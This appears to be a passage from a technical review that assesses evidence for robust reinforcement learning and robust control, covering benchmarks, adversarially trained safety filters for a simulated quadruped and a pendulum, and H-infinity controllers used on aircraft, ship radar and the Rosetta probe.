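*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) uses a similar worst-case test, again with ten random starts. It adds IWOCS, a method that searches for the worst fixed model instead of letting an adversary change the model during a run, and compares it with M2TD3, RARL and domain randomisation. IWOCS had weak worst-case scores on the Ant, the one robot on which M2TD3 had a clear lead.

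The true worst case may also lie between a grid's points, so the lowest score on the grid can be too optimistic. Robust control bounds the worst case from the pessimistic side. For a two-joint robot arm under LQR control, Seiler computed a region that must contain the arm's final position whenever the disturbance and the linear error at the second joint stay within given limits. The calculation took 102 seconds and relied on a linear model of small departures from one planned movement. Engineers could not easily write down such a model for a running robot with a neural-network policy.

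### Robust Gymnasium

Gu and colleagues cover far more kinds of fault in Robust Gymnasium. Their experiments are less useful for ranking methods, because they ran the standard and robust algorithms on different tasks. The results show that a method gets worse under a fault, but not whether a robust method would have done better than a standard one on the same task.

Gu and colleagues' clearest result comes from testing two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, on the Half-Cheetah task with random noise (standard deviation 0.1 or 0.15) added to the observations or actions. Scores fell quickly as the noise increased, and fell further if the noise appeared only after training. Training with random noise is a simple form of domain randomisation, so the result supports the modest claim that a policy performs better under a disturbance it was trained with.

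OMPO, one of the robust algorithms, lost much of its performance when gravity and wind varied for the Ant, or when the hopper's torso and foot changed length. Three others, RSC, ATLA and DBC, learned to open a door and lift an object with a robot arm, and RSC was the steadiest. But in these tasks, features of the scene changed together, such as the distance to the door and the height of its handle. This favored RSC, which was designed to resist misleading correlations, over ATLA, which trains against an adversary that tampers with observations. The server-room test also favored one of the methods it compared.

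In another experiment, a safe reinforcement learning method called PCRPO did better with disturbances than without them. This resembles the improvement that Pinto and colleagues saw on unchanged robots. If disturbances can improve training generally, researchers can attribute the gain to an adversary only if the benchmark also includes an ordinary policy trained with random noise.

Gu and colleagues also used a large language model as the adversary. They gave it a description of the task and the current state and score, and it returned a false observation for the policy. On the Ant, these attacks lowered PPO's performance more than random noise from the same range did, and attacks every 100 steps lowered it more than attacks every 500. But the language model had not been trained to find the most damaging observation, so a policy that withstands its attacks could still fail against a stronger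 adversary.

### Where the risk-averse policies are

Neither suite tests a policy that minimises entropic risk or CVaR. Zouitine and colleagues excluded a group of algorithms that learn only from the nominal model, which includes risk-averse ones. In their view, these algorithms perform worse because they can't use data from the rest of the uncertainty set, and they generally don't scale to complex tasks. Excluding them is reasonable in a benchmark of worst-case training, but it means the benchmark doesn't compare that training with risk aversion.

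A designer can combine the two by drawing many simulated robots at random and training only on the runs that perform worst. This method, EPOpt, amounts to minimising CVaR over models. In a master's thesis, Treede compared EPOpt with RARL and with ordinary training on a task in which a robot balances a ball on a plate while the physical parameters vary. This is the right comparison, but one balancing task can't show which method is better in general.

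None of these experiments meets all the conditions for a fair test. Such a test would train ordinary, domain-randomised, risk-averse and adversarial policies on the same tasks, with the same hyperparameter search and amount of computation, and would include faults that none of the methods was designed to handle.

### Hardware and safety filters

On real robots, domain randomisation has the stronger record. Even Zouitine and colleagues, who study worst-case training, describe domain randomisation's applications as convincing, citing OpenAI's robot hand that solves a Rubik's cube. Researchers have also flown an adversarially trained policy on a real quadcopter, transferring it directly from the simulator. It outperformed a PID controller, a conventional design that reacts to the present error, its running total and its rate of change. This shows that adversarial training can produce a policy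 that works outside the simulator. But a neural network and a PID controller differ in so many ways that the comparison gives little information about how much the adversary helped.

Testing on hardware whether the adversary itself helps would require flying a second network on the same quadcopter, trained with the same effort but with domain randomisation instead of an adversary. Without that comparison, the argument for preferring an adversary or a risk measure to domain randomisation on real robots relies on theory and simulation.

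The same is true so far of adversarially trained safety filters. Oh and colleagues tested theirs on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. An ordinary controller steered the robot forward while an adversary pushed its torso from any direction with up to 50 newtons of force. A run counted as a failure if any monitored corner of the torso came within 10 cm of the ground.

| Controller | Safe runs out of 50 |
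|---|---|
| No filter | 8 |
| Filter that switches to a backup policy at the last moment | 19 |
| Filter that makes the smallest correction needed | 50 |

The switching filter kept alternating between the ordinary controller and its backup, which often stopped the robot from making progress. The new filter made smaller corrections and allowed the robot to keep walking.

These numbers don't measure the benefit of adversarial training, because Oh and colleagues had also trained the switching filter's backup policy against an adversary. The gap between 19 and 50 comes from how the filter intervenes and from extra training of the adversary. The test also used the same learned adversary that the new filter uses to predict the worst push, so an unfamiliar adversary would be a harder test. Even if the test were representative, 50 safe runs would only rule out failure rates above 5.8% at 95% confidence.

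Oh and colleagues could check their method more rigorously on a pendulum, for which they calculated the exact set of safe states. The pendulum fails if it leans more than 60 degrees. At that angle, gravity accelerates it outward at 8.7 radians per second squared and the worst disturbance adds 0.5. The controller can supply at most 10, which leaves a margin of 0.8. The learned filter recovered nearly all of the exact safe set, while two hand-designed filters allowed much smaller sets. Each filter kept the pendulum up in all 20 runs under the worst disturbance calculated for it. The learned filter was therefore less conservative than the other two, with no measured difference in safety.

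### H-infinity controllers in service

H-infinity control has been used in real flight. *VSTOL first flight of an H-infinity control law* (Hyde, Glover and Shanks, 1995) describes a successful application to an aircraft that can take off and land vertically. Such an aircraft is hard to control because it hovers on engine thrust and then has to switch to flying on its wings.

Their method, H-infinity loop shaping, combines older engineering practice with the newer mathematics:

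1. The engineer chooses weights that make the loop's response L large at the frequencies where disturbances matter and small where sensor noise dominates or the model is poor.
2. An H-infinity calculation adjusts the controller to tolerate as much model error as possible while staying close to that shape.
3. The engineer checks the result and changes the weights if necessary.

The calculation usually changes little at very low or very high frequencies, because where L is very large or very small, it is far from −1 whatever its angle. Danger arises mainly near crossover, the frequency at which L has length 1, and the optimisation makes most of its changes there. A successful flight is therefore evidence for the whole procedure, including the engineer's choice of weights, but we can't infer from it how much the H-infinity step contributed.

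In 2008, Auger, Crawshaw and Hall reported another success with loop shaping, on a steerable radar tracker for ships. They found the method easy to apply with commercial software, and they didn't have to retune the controller for each installation. This is better evidence of robustness than a single flight, because the same controller worked on installations that differed. However, this is the designers' own account, and they didn't install a conventional controller alongside theirs for comparison.

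Engineers also used H-infinity methods to retune the orbit controller of Rosetta, the European Space Agency's comet probe. Retuning changes an existing controller's settings but keeps its form, which is attractive for a spacecraft already far from Earth. Because the controller kept its original form, the mission's success doesn't show how much the new settings helped. According to Seiler, MATLAB has been able to tune controllers of a fixed structure this way since 2010.

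Seiler has applied robust control to the flight control electronics of the Boeing 787, wind turbines, flexible aircraft, an uncrewed aircraft with a single aerodynamic control surface, and, with Seagate, hard disk drives with two-stage actuators. Some of these are commercial products, but several entries come from doctoral research, and his list includes no failure rates or performance figures.

None of these cases has a control group. To measure the benefit of an H-infinity controller, an operator would have to fly similar aircraft with a conventional controller under similar conditions and compare the number of failures. Few operators would accept the expense, and well-tested controllers fail so rarely that the comparison might take decades. Published cases are also skewed towards successes, since engineers seldom write papers about control laws they abandoned before the first flight.

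Experience in service shows that H-infinity methods can produce controllers good enough for demanding machines, and that engineers keep choosing them. It is much weaker evidence for adversarial reinforcement learning, which shares the minimax idea but lacks the stability margins that these engineers could check before running the machines.
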